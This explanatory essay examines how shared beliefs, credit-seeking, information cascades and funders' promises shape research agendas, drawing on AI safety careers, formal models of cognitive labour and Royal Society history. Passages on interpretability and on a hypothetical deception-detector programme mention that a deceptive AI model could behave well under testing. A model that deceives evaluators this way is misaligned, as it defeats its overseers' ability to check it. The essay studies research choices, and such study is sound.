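# How research communities' shared beliefs shape which AI safety problems get worked on

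## What is a research community, and what does it mean for its beliefs to set an agenda?

A research community is a group of researchers who work on related problems, judge one another's results, and share many beliefs about what is true and what is worth finding out. Its research agenda is the set of problems its members treat as worth working on, in order of priority. Sociologists and philosophers of science have studied how such beliefs affect research agendas, and political scientists have studied how they affect governments. The question of how beliefs affect agendas also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where people with similar training can spend their careers making AI systems more capable, making them pursue what people intend, or making them more useful to the people who work with them.

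### One researcher's choices

John Schulman has worked for employers associated with all three. He co-founded OpenAI and stayed for nearly nine years. According to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*, he led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, a rival company, to "deepen [his] focus on AI alignment", the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Five months later he left for Thinking Machines, a startup run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The startup's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* now describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

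There is little evidence that Schulman changed his mind twice about what matters. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that his reasons for leaving Anthropic were unclear and that the startup had not yet announced a product direction. His own message, in Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, mentions only an opportunity he found "extremely compelling". The mission statement came out in July 2026, well over a year after he joined. So he gave a research reason only for the first move, and he gave it in a public farewell in which he also took care to praise OpenAI's support for alignment work.

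Schulman said he wanted to "do research alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He had given similar advice years earlier in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020), which he first wrote in 2017 for newcomers at OpenAI. There he describes choosing problems as a taste that people develop by joining a strong group and asking experienced researchers what to work on. His doctoral adviser, Pieter Abbeel, set the goal for the first half of his PhD, getting robots to handle things like rope and clothes, and Schulman chose how to pursue it. He also recommends picking a goal by developing "a vision of some new AI capabilities". He did not argue that a goal in machine learning should be a new capability, which suggests, but does not prove, that his readers also took this for granted.

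Reviewers and employers influence the choice earlier in a career. In *Practicing AI research*, Wei recalls that as a beginner he aimed for as many conference acceptances as possible. He thinks that is fine for getting a PhD place or a job, but that he overdid it, which led to some incremental work in 2021. Funders determine which options exist. According to Neowin, Murati's company had raised over $100 million by the time Schulman left Anthropic. He could not have gone there without investors willing to back a company with no announced product.

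Employers also compete for researchers who have already chosen what to work on. In January 2026 OpenAI hired researchers away from Thinking Machines, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that new laboratories may struggle to compete with established ones. The researchers could have moved for pay, computing power or old friends without changing their beliefs about which research matters.

### Epistemic communities and their neighbours

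The most exact term for a group whose beliefs hold it together comes from the study of international relations. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue on expertise and policy, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

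1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which actions would lead to which outcomes;
3. notions of validity, meaning criteria that the community itself sets for weighing evidence;
4. a policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices directed at a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

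Under the validity criterion, the community judges its own evidence. Ernst Haas, another political scientist, had described epistemic communities as accepting outside tests of their beliefs. Peter Haas was sceptical of such universal standards and doubted that outsiders could usually evaluate a community's claims.

Members of an epistemic community share values, whereas members of a discipline or profession may share a body of knowledge and a way of explaining things without wanting the same outcomes. In Haas's example, economists as a whole form a profession, and Keynesians, who share a view of what governments should do, can form an epistemic community within it. Machine learning looks like a discipline by this test, because people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down use the same methods and publish at the same conferences.

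In Haas's scheme, interest groups share aims but not causal beliefs. As a test, he proposes that if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This standard is demanding, and Haas gives a reason to doubt that real communities meet it. He writes that members' institutional ties and informal networks give them moral support for unpopular beliefs but also inhibit them from recanting later. A community that makes recanting difficult may therefore behave much like an interest group when new evidence contradicts its beliefs.

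A learned society, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a formal membership body that runs meetings, journals and prizes for a discipline. Members don't have to accept any particular causal theory or policy, so a society can include several epistemic communities that disagree, or none.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina uses the term *epistemic culture* for the everyday practices by which a field produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Her paper *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* compares experimental high-energy physics with molecular biology and finds that the two sciences mean different things by empirical research. The physicists put much of their effort into understanding their own detectors, while the molecular biologists, when a procedure failed, tended to vary it until some version worked. Neither habit depends on a policy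 aim. Two AI researchers can likewise share an epistemic culture, running the same kind of experiment on the same kind of model, while belonging to epistemic communities with opposite policy aims.

Haas developed the concept of epistemic communities to explain how experts influence governments. Using it to explain what researchers choose to work on extends the concept in a way that has not been heavily tested. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not evolved much since 1992 and that most studies looked at groups of scientists in single cases. Scholars, including Ahmed and colleagues (2024), have nonetheless applied the label to AI safety.

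### Three kinds of AI work

**Capabilities research** is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A clear example is Schulman's graduate-school project to get a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run from scratch. Tests of what AI systems can do are a borderline case. METR, an evaluation group, tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Measuring an ability does not raise it, and people worried about dangerous abilities have good reason to measure them. But developers can train towards any measure they care about, and Thinking Machines calls this time horizon the common measure of AI intelligence today.

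**AI safety research** is work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. This broad definition follows the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it is the best one available and that many people in the field use a narrower one. **Alignment research** is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. One example is debate, in which an AI system answers a question that its human supervisor cannot check directly, and a second system (often a copy of the first) challenges the answer. Researchers hope that the supervisor can judge who won and use that verdict to train the system. They can test such methods by "sandwiching", which means choosing a subject that the model knows better than the supervisor but less well than an expert, then having the expert grade how well the supervisor did.

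The borderline case in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. It relies on the fact that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among methods for reducing harm, but it is also part of what made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use. Anyone who measures alignment work by counting papers has to decide whether to include RLHF, and the total will depend on that decision.

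**Human-augmenting AI** is AI that its makers design and judge by how much it improves people's performance, regardless of what it can do alone. A clear example would be a tool for reading medical scans whose makers compare radiologists' performance with and without it, and keep only the changes that help the radiologists. Thinking Machines is a borderline case. It is building models that a user can interrupt and correct live, which fits the definition. It also trains models to compete at the frontier, on the grounds that "sharp instruments extend human will", and by that reasoning almost any gain in capability counts as augmentation. The definition depends on how makers judge success, but the company argues that what people and machines accomplish together is complex to measure and that no laboratory can measure it alone. Until somebody does measure it, outsiders will struggle to distinguish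 the company's frontier training from ordinary capabilities research.

### Four kinds of shared belief

Haas's causal beliefs, values and notions of validity could each move a researcher from one problem to another. Researchers also hold beliefs about one another.

Some shared beliefs are about facts, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive. A researcher who expects machines to outdo human experts within two years has little reason to begin a ten-year programme of theory, unless she also expects the machines to finish it. Another such belief is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 conclusion that general methods which scale with computation beat methods that build in human expertise. In *Human-Pilled*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) describes the AI industry as a whole as true believers in the bitter lesson, and he believes it too. But he wants researchers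 to study how AI could create new economic opportunities for people, and complains that the laboratories study rogue AI and job losses instead. His company sells human expertise, so he has a stake in the matter. If he and the laboratories both accept the bitter lesson, it cannot explain why their agendas differ.

Beliefs about values concern which harms matter most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini document that safety researchers and organisations tend to define the field by catastrophic risk from future systems, which pushes bias, privacy and misinformation to its margins. They would prefer to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Such disputes are hard to classify as disagreements about values, because people with the same values may rank the problems differently if they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

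Beliefs about method concern what counts as evidence. Many safety researchers think that watching a model's behaviour will never be enough to rule out deception, since a deceptive model could behave well under test. This belief leads almost directly to interpretability research, which studies the model's internal computations. Beliefs about method can also narrow a field. People who see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, even if those arguments are relevant to preventing harm.

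Some of a research community's beliefs are about what other people will fund, publish or admire. *ML safety research advice* recommends that newcomers read a paper, predict what its reviewers wrote, and then check their predictions, partly so that they can tailor their own research "to increase acceptance odds". It also warns that the machine learning community is not necessarily right. The alignment researcher Ethan Perez gives a milder example of this influence in an interview with Henry Sleight, *How I select alignment research projects*. He says he has no particularly strong intuitions about alignment, and that a topic such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) seems worth some work partly because "this is a thing that people talk about".

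Perez treats his colleagues' attention as evidence that a problem is important, so he would presumably drop the topic if he learned that they were mistaken. The author who writes for reviewers would not have that reason to stop. Beliefs about what reviewers like can therefore lead to a great deal of work that nobody, including the reviewers, thinks is important.

### What a claim of influence has to beat

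To say that a shared belief set an agenda is to claim that people would have worked on other problems if they had held a different belief but had the same money, tools and staff. Haas calls the techniques for showing influence "straightforward but painstaking". To show a community's influence on policy, the investigator identifies its members, establishes what they believed from early publications, speeches and interviews, and traces what they did. The investigator then looks for credible outcomes that their influence foreclosed, and for other explanations of the same events. Haas also asks for comparisons between places where the community was and was not active, and between the periods before, during and after its activity.

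Carried over to research agendas, the method has four main rivals to rule out.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared belief | People change topic after changing their minds, while their funding, tools and employer stay the same |
| New technical opportunity | Work rises soon after a new method appears, even among researchers who disagree about which problems matter |
| Money | Work rises after funders commit to a topic and falls when they leave, whatever researchers say is important |
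| Commercial demand | Companies move further than universities do, and towards problems whose solutions sell |
| Entry of new people | The field's average topic shifts while those already in it carry on as before |

Real episodes rarely fit one row. While Schulman was working on his running robot, DeepMind showed that a method called Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the long-run value of each action, could play Atari video games. Schulman recalls that many people "jumped on the bandwagon". The result was a real technical opportunity, and a researcher who took up Q-learning may have been responding sensibly to it or following the crowd. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and judged it a poor approach for his robot, so he stayed with policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly. They led to the algorithms he is best known for. One way to test for crowd-following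 would be to count how many other researchers switched to Q-learning even though it suited their problems badly, since technical promise alone would not explain those switches.

Recruitment can make a community seem to have more influence on its members than it does. Haas observes that members of an epistemic community tend to join groups that already reflect their principles. If everyone in a laboratory fears AI catastrophe and works on preventing it, the laboratory may simply have hired people who already held that belief and worked on that problem. Surveys taken at one moment cannot separate recruitment from persuasion, but records that follow the same people for years can, provided they capture what each person believed before joining.

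Money is harder still to separate from belief, because funders have beliefs too. A foundation that thinks AI could be catastrophic may pay for alignment research, and the grant will look like the cause of that research in any dataset of budgets and papers. The order of events helps a little, because researchers who took up a topic before the grants arrived were not chasing them. It also helps to look at researchers who have secure salaries and don't need the foundation's money. If they move to alignment as well, they probably came to the argument for it some way other than through the funding.

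## How can a shared belief change which problem each researcher picks?

Researchers choose problems based partly on what they think will work and partly on what they think their colleagues are doing, believe, or will reward. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have modelled these influences separately. The models are simple enough to show exactly where a shared belief affects the choice, but most leave out money.

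### Spreading people over rival approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of perfectly reasonable scientists could do worse than a community of vain ones. He imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory, an older account of burning, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 in the morning, and an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry that afternoon, and nobody would keep testing whether the old theory could recover. Kitcher thought such a community was badly run. He was grateful for people like Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces.

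A community's division of cognitive labour is how its researchers are spread across rival approaches. Kitcher gives each approach a return function, p(n), the chance that it delivers the answer if n people work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that represents the approach's intrinsic prospects. One form he uses is p(1−e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the chance rises as people join, with the first few adding the most.

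Suppose 100 researchers can each join approach A or approach B, which succeed or fail independently. With n workers, A's chance of success is 0.6(1−e^(−n/20)) and B's is 0.4(1−e^(−n/20)). If each researcher joins the approach more likely to work, all 100 join A, and the chance of success is about 60 per cent. Most of them add very little. Moving 37 of them to B would lower A's chance of success by only about two percentage points and give B a 34 per cent chance.

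Kitcher's second community consists of "ruthless egoists" who want a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win, so each of its n workers has a p(n)/n chance of the prize. With all 100 people on A, each has a 0.6 per cent chance. The first person to switch to B would have a chance of about 2 per cent. People keep switching until it would no longer improve their chances, which happens with 63 on A and 37 on B.

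| How the 100 researchers are spread | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 63 on A, 37 on B (the credit-seekers' split) | 0.574 | 0.337 | 0.718 |
| 58 on A, 42 on B (the best possible split) | 0.567 | 0.351 | 0.719 |

The egoists come within about a tenth of a percentage point of the best result that any planner could achieve.

If all 100 egoists wrongly believe B's ceiling is 0.1, the first person to leave A would expect a chance of about 0.49 per cent, which is worse than the 0.6 per cent she already has. Nobody joins B, and the community's chance of success falls back to 0.60. The false belief alone accounts for this drop of 12 percentage points, since the people, tools and prize are the same. Any shared estimate of B's ceiling below about 0.12 would have the same effect. Because nobody works on B, no results come in that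 could correct the mistake.

Agreeing that A is better does no harm in this example, where even the 37 people working on B think so. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, and how people divide between A and B depends on how much worse they think B is. Credit-seeking can also divide people badly when their beliefs are true. If B's ceiling really were 0.1, the best plan would still put about 24 people on it, for an overall chance of success of about 0.615, but nobody seeking the prize would choose B.

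Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve almost nothing and progress then speeds up. Suppose B works like this and reaches its ceiling of 0.4 with 30 workers, while the other researchers are all on A, which is already at its ceiling. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a researcher who moved to B alone would have about a 0.13 per cent chance of the prize, which is worse than her chance on A, so she stays. If six people moved together, each would have about a 0.69 per cent chance, which is better than staying. Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can help science, because a laboratory head who changes her mind brings her students along. So one laboratory head's belief about B can matter more than the same belief held by several students in different laboratories.

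All of this relies on strong assumptions. Kitcher assumed that researchers know the return functions, can recognise a correct answer when they see one, and can switch approaches without losing anything. Real researchers lose time and publications when they change topic. He also assumed that at most one approach could succeed, whereas in the example above both can succeed independently. If A and B shared a doubtful premise, they would tend to fail together, and splitting researchers between them would gain less.

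The model also compares methods for solving one problem, whereas a research agenda ranks different problems. Researchers who disagree about which outcomes are valuable have no single chance of success to maximise. Kitcher's general formulation allows scientists to have different goals, but he drops this complication before calculating anything. The model can describe how credit affects people's choice between making AI more capable and making it safer, but it can't be used to calculate the best split between the two.

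### Credit for being first

Science has something close to Kitcher's prize in the priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery and little or none to others who were close behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes that benefits society. Someone choosing a programme has to consider how likely it is to succeed and how likely she is to make the discovery first if it does. The second consideration pushes her towards less crowded programmes.

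For this to work, a scientist has to know how many others are working on each programme. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that scientists usually know this, and simulated what happens when they don't. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a 35-by-35 surface with edges that wrapped around, and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain radius. Distance represented lack of communication. The scientists chose between two projects with the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but the second needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist's reward depended on how much she added to her project's chance of success.

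When all the scientists could see each other, the model reproduced the sensible split between projects that Kitcher and Strevens had predicted. When they could see no farther than 12 units, most of them crowded into the easier project, and below 7 units none worked on the harder one. In a small community it makes sense for everyone to take the easier project, and a scientist who can see only a few colleagues behaves as if her community were small. These distances depend on how densely the scientists are packed, so the figures don't carry over to real fields. But the simulation shows that people can abandon a project without thinking badly of it, because they are wrong about what everyone else is working on.

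Researchers also need to expect that they'll get the credit they earn. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider modelled what happens when two people make the same discovery independently. News of it travels through a network of colleagues, who each credit the discoverer they hear about first. A discoverer wins the prestige if two thirds of the network credit her. Well-connected people win more often because their news travels faster. In one version of the model, one group had entered the field early, and another, equally able group had at first found it hard to get in. Members of the established group won about 42 per cent of contests against the newcomers and lost about 17 per cent, with the rest tied. Two researchers could therefore agree about a topic's prospects and still choose different problems, because one has reason to think that colleagues will overlook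 her.

In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argued that the case for the priority rule assumes that published findings would hold up if someone repeated the work, and that the rule also discourages people from checking. If an early result makes B look hopeless, a researcher gets little credit for repeating the experiment, even though an error in that result could keep everyone off B for years. Strevens, too, came to worry about misallocation, and in *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) he examined ways the rule could leave one programme with far more researchers than it should have.

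If researchers spread out across topics because they seek credit, learning that a topic is crowded should make them less likely to enter it, controlling for how promising the topic is. If it makes them more likely to enter, the Kitcher–Strevens mechanism is too weak to explain their choices.

### Learning from each other too quickly

In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds from the start. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modeled researchers who have to learn the odds, and found that talking to each other less can help them.

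He illustrated the problem with four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are unsure whether a new one is better. They can learn more about the new one only by trying it. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but each trial has a 40 per cent chance of suggesting otherwise, and both do. The four share their results and update by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. The most optimistic of them now puts the chance at 0.46, so all four use the old treatment. They never discover their mistake, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one.

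This happens 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have tried the treatment again. The researchers lost the better treatment because they all saw the same unlucky data at once, not because anyone was irrational or badly informed.

Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes and arrangements, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher hears only from the two beside her, found the better option more often than groups where everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, notes that in groups of ten, fully connected researchers who reached the truth did so about five times faster than those in a ring. Both good and bad news spread slowly in a sparse network,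 so some people keep trying the unpopular option in the meantime. This also happens in Kitcher's ideal community, but here these people are working on what they think is best.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the difference between the networks vanishes for most settings of Zollman's model, although he had believed that their ordering held for any setting. Zollman had compared two nearly identical options, which succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

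Larger groups also gained less from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original options, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, and probably few fields would wait almost a hundred times as long for that improvement.

So the effect occurs in the model only in hard cases, with few researchers, little data per round and options that are difficult to tell apart. Some young research fields may be like that. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities the models represent, but they mention two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence of a similar effect. In one, less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

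Even where the problem exists, cutting people off from good data is an odd way to solve it. The same researchers point out that a community could instead include some people who are stubborn or who keep exploring options they don't favour, or it could demand more data before dropping a theory. In all the models they discuss, the important thing seems to be that differences of opinion last for a while.

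Zollman's model assumes that researchers report their results honestly, agree on how to read them, and always work on whatever they think is best. If a field dropped an approach after a few discouraging results, someone could test his explanation by checking whether loosely connected groups kept working on it longer. Researchers could also retest dropped approaches. If these almost never turned out to be any good, premature agreement would not be harming the field much.

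### Following other people's choices

In Zollman's model, researchers see each other's data. In practice, a researcher often sees only what her colleagues have chosen to work on and has to guess why. In the early 1990s, economists modelled how this can go wrong as an *information cascade*.

Suppose that 100 researchers each have a private hunch about which of two topics, A or B, is better, and that each hunch has a 70 per cent chance of being right. They choose one after another, seeing earlier choices but not the hunches behind them. If the first two both choose B, the third should too, even if her own hunch favours A, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that.

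If researchers who find the evidence evenly balanced go with their own hunch, the group gets stuck on the worse topic about 16 per cent of the time. A vote on all 100 hunches would pick the worse topic less than once in 10,000 tries, but most of those hunches never become public.

A cascade calls for the opposite remedy from Zollman's, because it happens when people pool too little information, whereas his groups go wrong by pooling misleading data too fast. Communicating less could therefore make things worse in a field where researchers mainly watch which topics are popular. Perez says situational awareness seems worth some work partly because people talk about it. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone reasoned this way, a topic's popularity would mostly reflect what a few early people happened to think.

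Researchers with the same information and incentives may pick the same topic without looking at each other, which is not a cascade. The model applies only when people choose in sequence, have private information, and take earlier choices as evidence. It also predicts that a cascade is fragile, because it depends on only two or three hunches. One solid public result against the topic should be enough to make people leave. If they stay after several such results, something other than the cascade is keeping them there.

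That something could be conformity, meaning going along with colleagues for the sake of agreement. A conformist may think the crowd is wrong, whereas a follower in a cascade believes it is probably right. In a separate model of conformity, Zollman (2010) found that conformity made people more reliable in some contexts. This makes sense because someone who ignores her own misleading evidence to agree with better-informed colleagues will be right more often. He also found that where conformity did harm, some ways of reducing it did not help.

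Asking researchers anonymously which topic is best can distinguish a cascade from conformity. A follower in a cascade should name the popular topic, while a conformist should name the one she actually prefers. If researchers give the same answers in private as in public, conformity is a poor explanation for their agenda.

### Promises that become requirements

The discussion so far has treated each researcher as choosing alone. The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente developed partly with Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, studies how researchers and funders commit one another to a future they have talked about. The central claim of Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises are "converted into requirements". His cases included the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

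The process works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers make a broad promise, usually linked to a problem that people already consider urgent. Their record and their connections make it more or less credible.
2. A funder or a company takes the promise seriously and asks what it would take to fulfil it, so the talk moves from a possible world to particular functions that the technology must have.
3. Those functions become the terms of a programme with money, staff and some protection from competing demands.
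4. The researchers now have to deliver what they earlier said was possible. Their results, or their explanations for the lack of them, lead to the next and usually narrower promise.

Imagine a research group that tells a foundation it could one day detect deception inside a neural network. The foundation pays for a detector that works on particular models by a particular date. A new member of the group may have preferred to study whether deception is a single thing that a detector could find, but her job is now to build the detector. Other groups notice the programme and explain in their own grant applications how they would contribute to it. After a few years, a laboratory in the field would look negligent if it didn't work on detectors.

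The promise can shape the new member's choice of problem even if she doubts it, as long as she believes the foundation will hold her to it. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) describes such promises as making a new technology appear necessary, or at least highly desirable, and as coordinating the expectations of the many actors who sign up to them. This mechanism is harder to reverse than a cascade because someone who privately loses faith in the detector still has a deliverable to produce.

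The evidence that promises work like this comes mostly from case studies, and some of the cases don't fit. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) follows advanced biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into gas for energy, from the late 1970s through two cycles of hype and disappointment. Changes in the surrounding context influenced expectations more than earlier expectations or technical progress did. If each promise had generated the next, earlier expectations should have mattered more.

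Promises can also fail at the second step. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* looks at two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, where broad promises were influential in policy debates but left companies reluctant to invest in anything concrete. Nobody had said who would want which product, so everyone waited for someone else to go first. A vague promise may therefore win political support without getting anyone to do the work.

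The mechanism therefore assumes that somebody turns the promise into specific demands and has the power to enforce them. Funding calls and grant reports should show this. If the mechanism is working, the demands should become more specific over time, and groups that ignore them should lose support. If funders renew grants whether or not anyone delivers, or if the demands follow energy prices and elections more closely than they follow earlier promises, the cycle is not setting the agenda.

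### Agendas that few people privately favour

A researcher can keep working on a problem she has doubts about because she promised to, or because she is wrong about what her colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. This can keep a research agenda going after nearly everyone has stopped believing in it, or keep anyone from working on a problem that many researchers favor.

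Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers privately think a neglected topic deserves more work, but each of them believes that only about 15 colleagues agree. Each would write a proposal on it only if she thought that at least 30 agreed, so none of them does. The next conference has no papers on the topic, and everyone mistakenly takes this as further evidence that the others aren't interested. Even a reviewer who likes the topic may mark down the rare paper about it because she thinks the community won't care.

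In pluralistic ignorance, people keep their private opinion but are wrong about the crowd's, whereas in a cascade they adopt the crowd's opinion as their own. This affects how an agenda might change, because people in a cascade need new evidence about the topic, while an anonymous poll may be enough for people in pluralistic ignorance.

The explanation requires three things. Researchers must misjudge their colleagues' views, they must choose their work partly on the basis of those misjudgements, and they must have few safe ways of finding out that they are wrong. A survey that compares researchers' own views with their guesses about colleagues' views can establish the first but not the second, because people may misjudge their field and still choose their topics for the salary or the computing power. A better test would give a random half of the researchers the true figures for their colleagues'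 views, then compare what the two halves proposed over the following year or two. If they proposed the same things, the misjudgement was not affecting their choice of problems.

Anyone running such an experiment would also have to ask the right people. A researcher who wants a grant depends on a few reviewers and programme officers, whose views may differ from those of the field as a whole. She could misjudge her average colleague's views and still be right that the panel would turn her down.

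## How have learned societies made topics respectable or kept them out?

A learned society chooses the talks at its meetings, the papers in its journals and the topics of its official reports, though it rarely tells members what to study. Researchers can reasonably treat these choices as signs of what their colleagues will accept. A society can therefore correct a researcher's mistaken belief that nobody else takes a topic seriously, or reinforce it. It is hard to show that a society had either effect, because societies tend to take up topics that are already gaining support.

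### The Royal Society and useful science

The American sociologist Robert Merton made an early attempt to count what a society's members worked on. His book *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England* (1938) is about the rise of science around the Royal Society of London. It is best known for arguing that Puritan values helped science to grow, and Merton estimated in 1970 that nine in ten discussions of the book dealt only with that argument. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) draws attention to four later chapters, where Merton asked what had steered scientists towards some problems and away from others. Merton said he preferred this part of the book.

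For these chapters he went through the society's records for 1661, 1662, 1686 and 1687 and sorted the research by its link to practical needs. He classed some of it as pure science and linked the rest to economic or military problems such as draining mines, finding a ship's position or improving guns. The link was direct if a researcher set out to solve the practical problem, and indirect if the problem's importance had drawn attention to an underlying scientific question.

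Merton concluded that practical needs prompted 30 to 60 per cent of members' research, according to Auping's Dutch critique, *Een kritiek op Robert Merton’s ’Science Technology and Society*, which calls the measure crude. That should leave 40 to 70 per cent for pure science, though Auping gives 30 to 70. Merton's range is presumably wide because it depends on how much of the indirect work one counts. Mining and metallurgy alone made up 18 per cent of the projects members discussed at meetings.

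The society's minutes, the *Journal Book Original*, illustrate what there was to classify. In one run of entries from the early 1660s, Dr Goddard read an account of refining gold with antimony, Sir Robert Moray described a way to sound the depth of water without a line, and Sir William Petty proposed a standard for the speed of swimming bodies. The society also told its operator to find out how long fishermen keep their fish without feeding them. Moray's method would clearly help a navigator. Petty's standard might have helped a shipbuilder, or he might have been asking about motion in fluids whether or not the answer was useful. The society's order to print Newton's *Principia*, on 19 May 1686, is also a single entry, so a tally of entries gives the laws of motion about as much weight as the inquiry about fish.

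The indirect category is the hardest to interpret. Newton's theory of the moon offered a possible way to find longitude at sea, so Merton could treat it as work that navigation had encouraged. But an astronomer with no interest in navigation also had good reasons to want such a theory. Merton granted that many of the problems followed from earlier scientific work, and that members might have divided their attention in much the same way without any outside pressure. Counting four years of minutes can't establish whether outside pressure made a difference, because the count includes no comparable researchers who were free of pressure from merchants and admirals.

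The society also had reason to exaggerate how useful its work was. Merton used Thomas Sprat's 1667 history of the society as evidence, but Auping notes that Sprat wrote it more or less on commission, to sell the new science to the public. A request from outside the society is better evidence. When England was running short of timber for ships, the navy's commissioners asked the society for advice, and Goddard, the diarist John Evelyn and several other members responded with work on trees. Examples like this are more persuasive than the percentages because the demand came first and named people acted on it, though they don't show how common such requests were.

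Merton's better-known argument is about how science as a whole became respectable. He counted 42 Puritans among 68 of the society's scientists in 1663 (62 per cent), far above the Puritans' share of the population. Enebakk relies here on the sociologist Gary Abraham, who thinks people have misread Merton as saying that members took up science because they were Puritans. Abraham reads Merton as arguing that Puritan values such as usefulness gave other people a reason to approve of those who took up science.

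Auping reads Merton's argument as a claim about motives, and objects that Merton never really tested it. Merton bases his idea of a Puritan largely on one preacher, Richard Baxter, whom he cites 31 times, while he cites all other primary sources only six times in total. He also lumps together churches that differed a great deal. Auping found 11 expressions of a drive to achieve per thousand lines in John Calvin's autobiographical writings, and none in those of George Fox, who founded the Quakers. But Auping's measure is also rough, since a second coder found 27 in Calvin.

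The Royal Society worked through its meetings and its power to print. There is little evidence that it used them to change what its members studied, because Merton's figures mostly concern whether practical needs reached the society. Isolating the society's effect would require comparing its members with similar researchers who never joined, starting before the members were elected.

### Geoengineering and the 2009 report

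The Royal Society's 2009 report *Geoengineering the Climate* is a better test of whether a society can start a field, because other people have counted the field's papers. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the Earth's climate on a large scale to reduce global warming. The report divided it into two kinds. Carbon dioxide removal takes carbon out of the air, for example by fertilising the ocean so that more algae grow. Solar radiation management reflects some sunlight back into space, for example by putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere.

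Geoengineering had long been at the margins of climate science. In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay that presented injecting sulphates into the stratosphere as a far from ideal but increasingly necessary response to governments' failure to act on climate change. Bellamy and Lezaun (2015) write in *Crafting a public for geoengineering* that scientists then began to discuss the feasibility of such technologies openly, and that the Royal Society stepped in to bring some rigour to a conversation that was already growing fast. Crutzen's prize presumably made him hard to dismiss, but there is no way to tell whether his argument or his reputation persuaded people.

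Research on geoengineering was already growing quickly before the 2009 report, so the subject may already have been respectable enough to study. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) found 825 publications on the subject between 1971 and 2013. The annual number more than tripled from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, then reached 115 in 2010 and 153 in 2013. Because papers take time to write and review, work on many of the 2008 publications must have started in 2007 or earlier.

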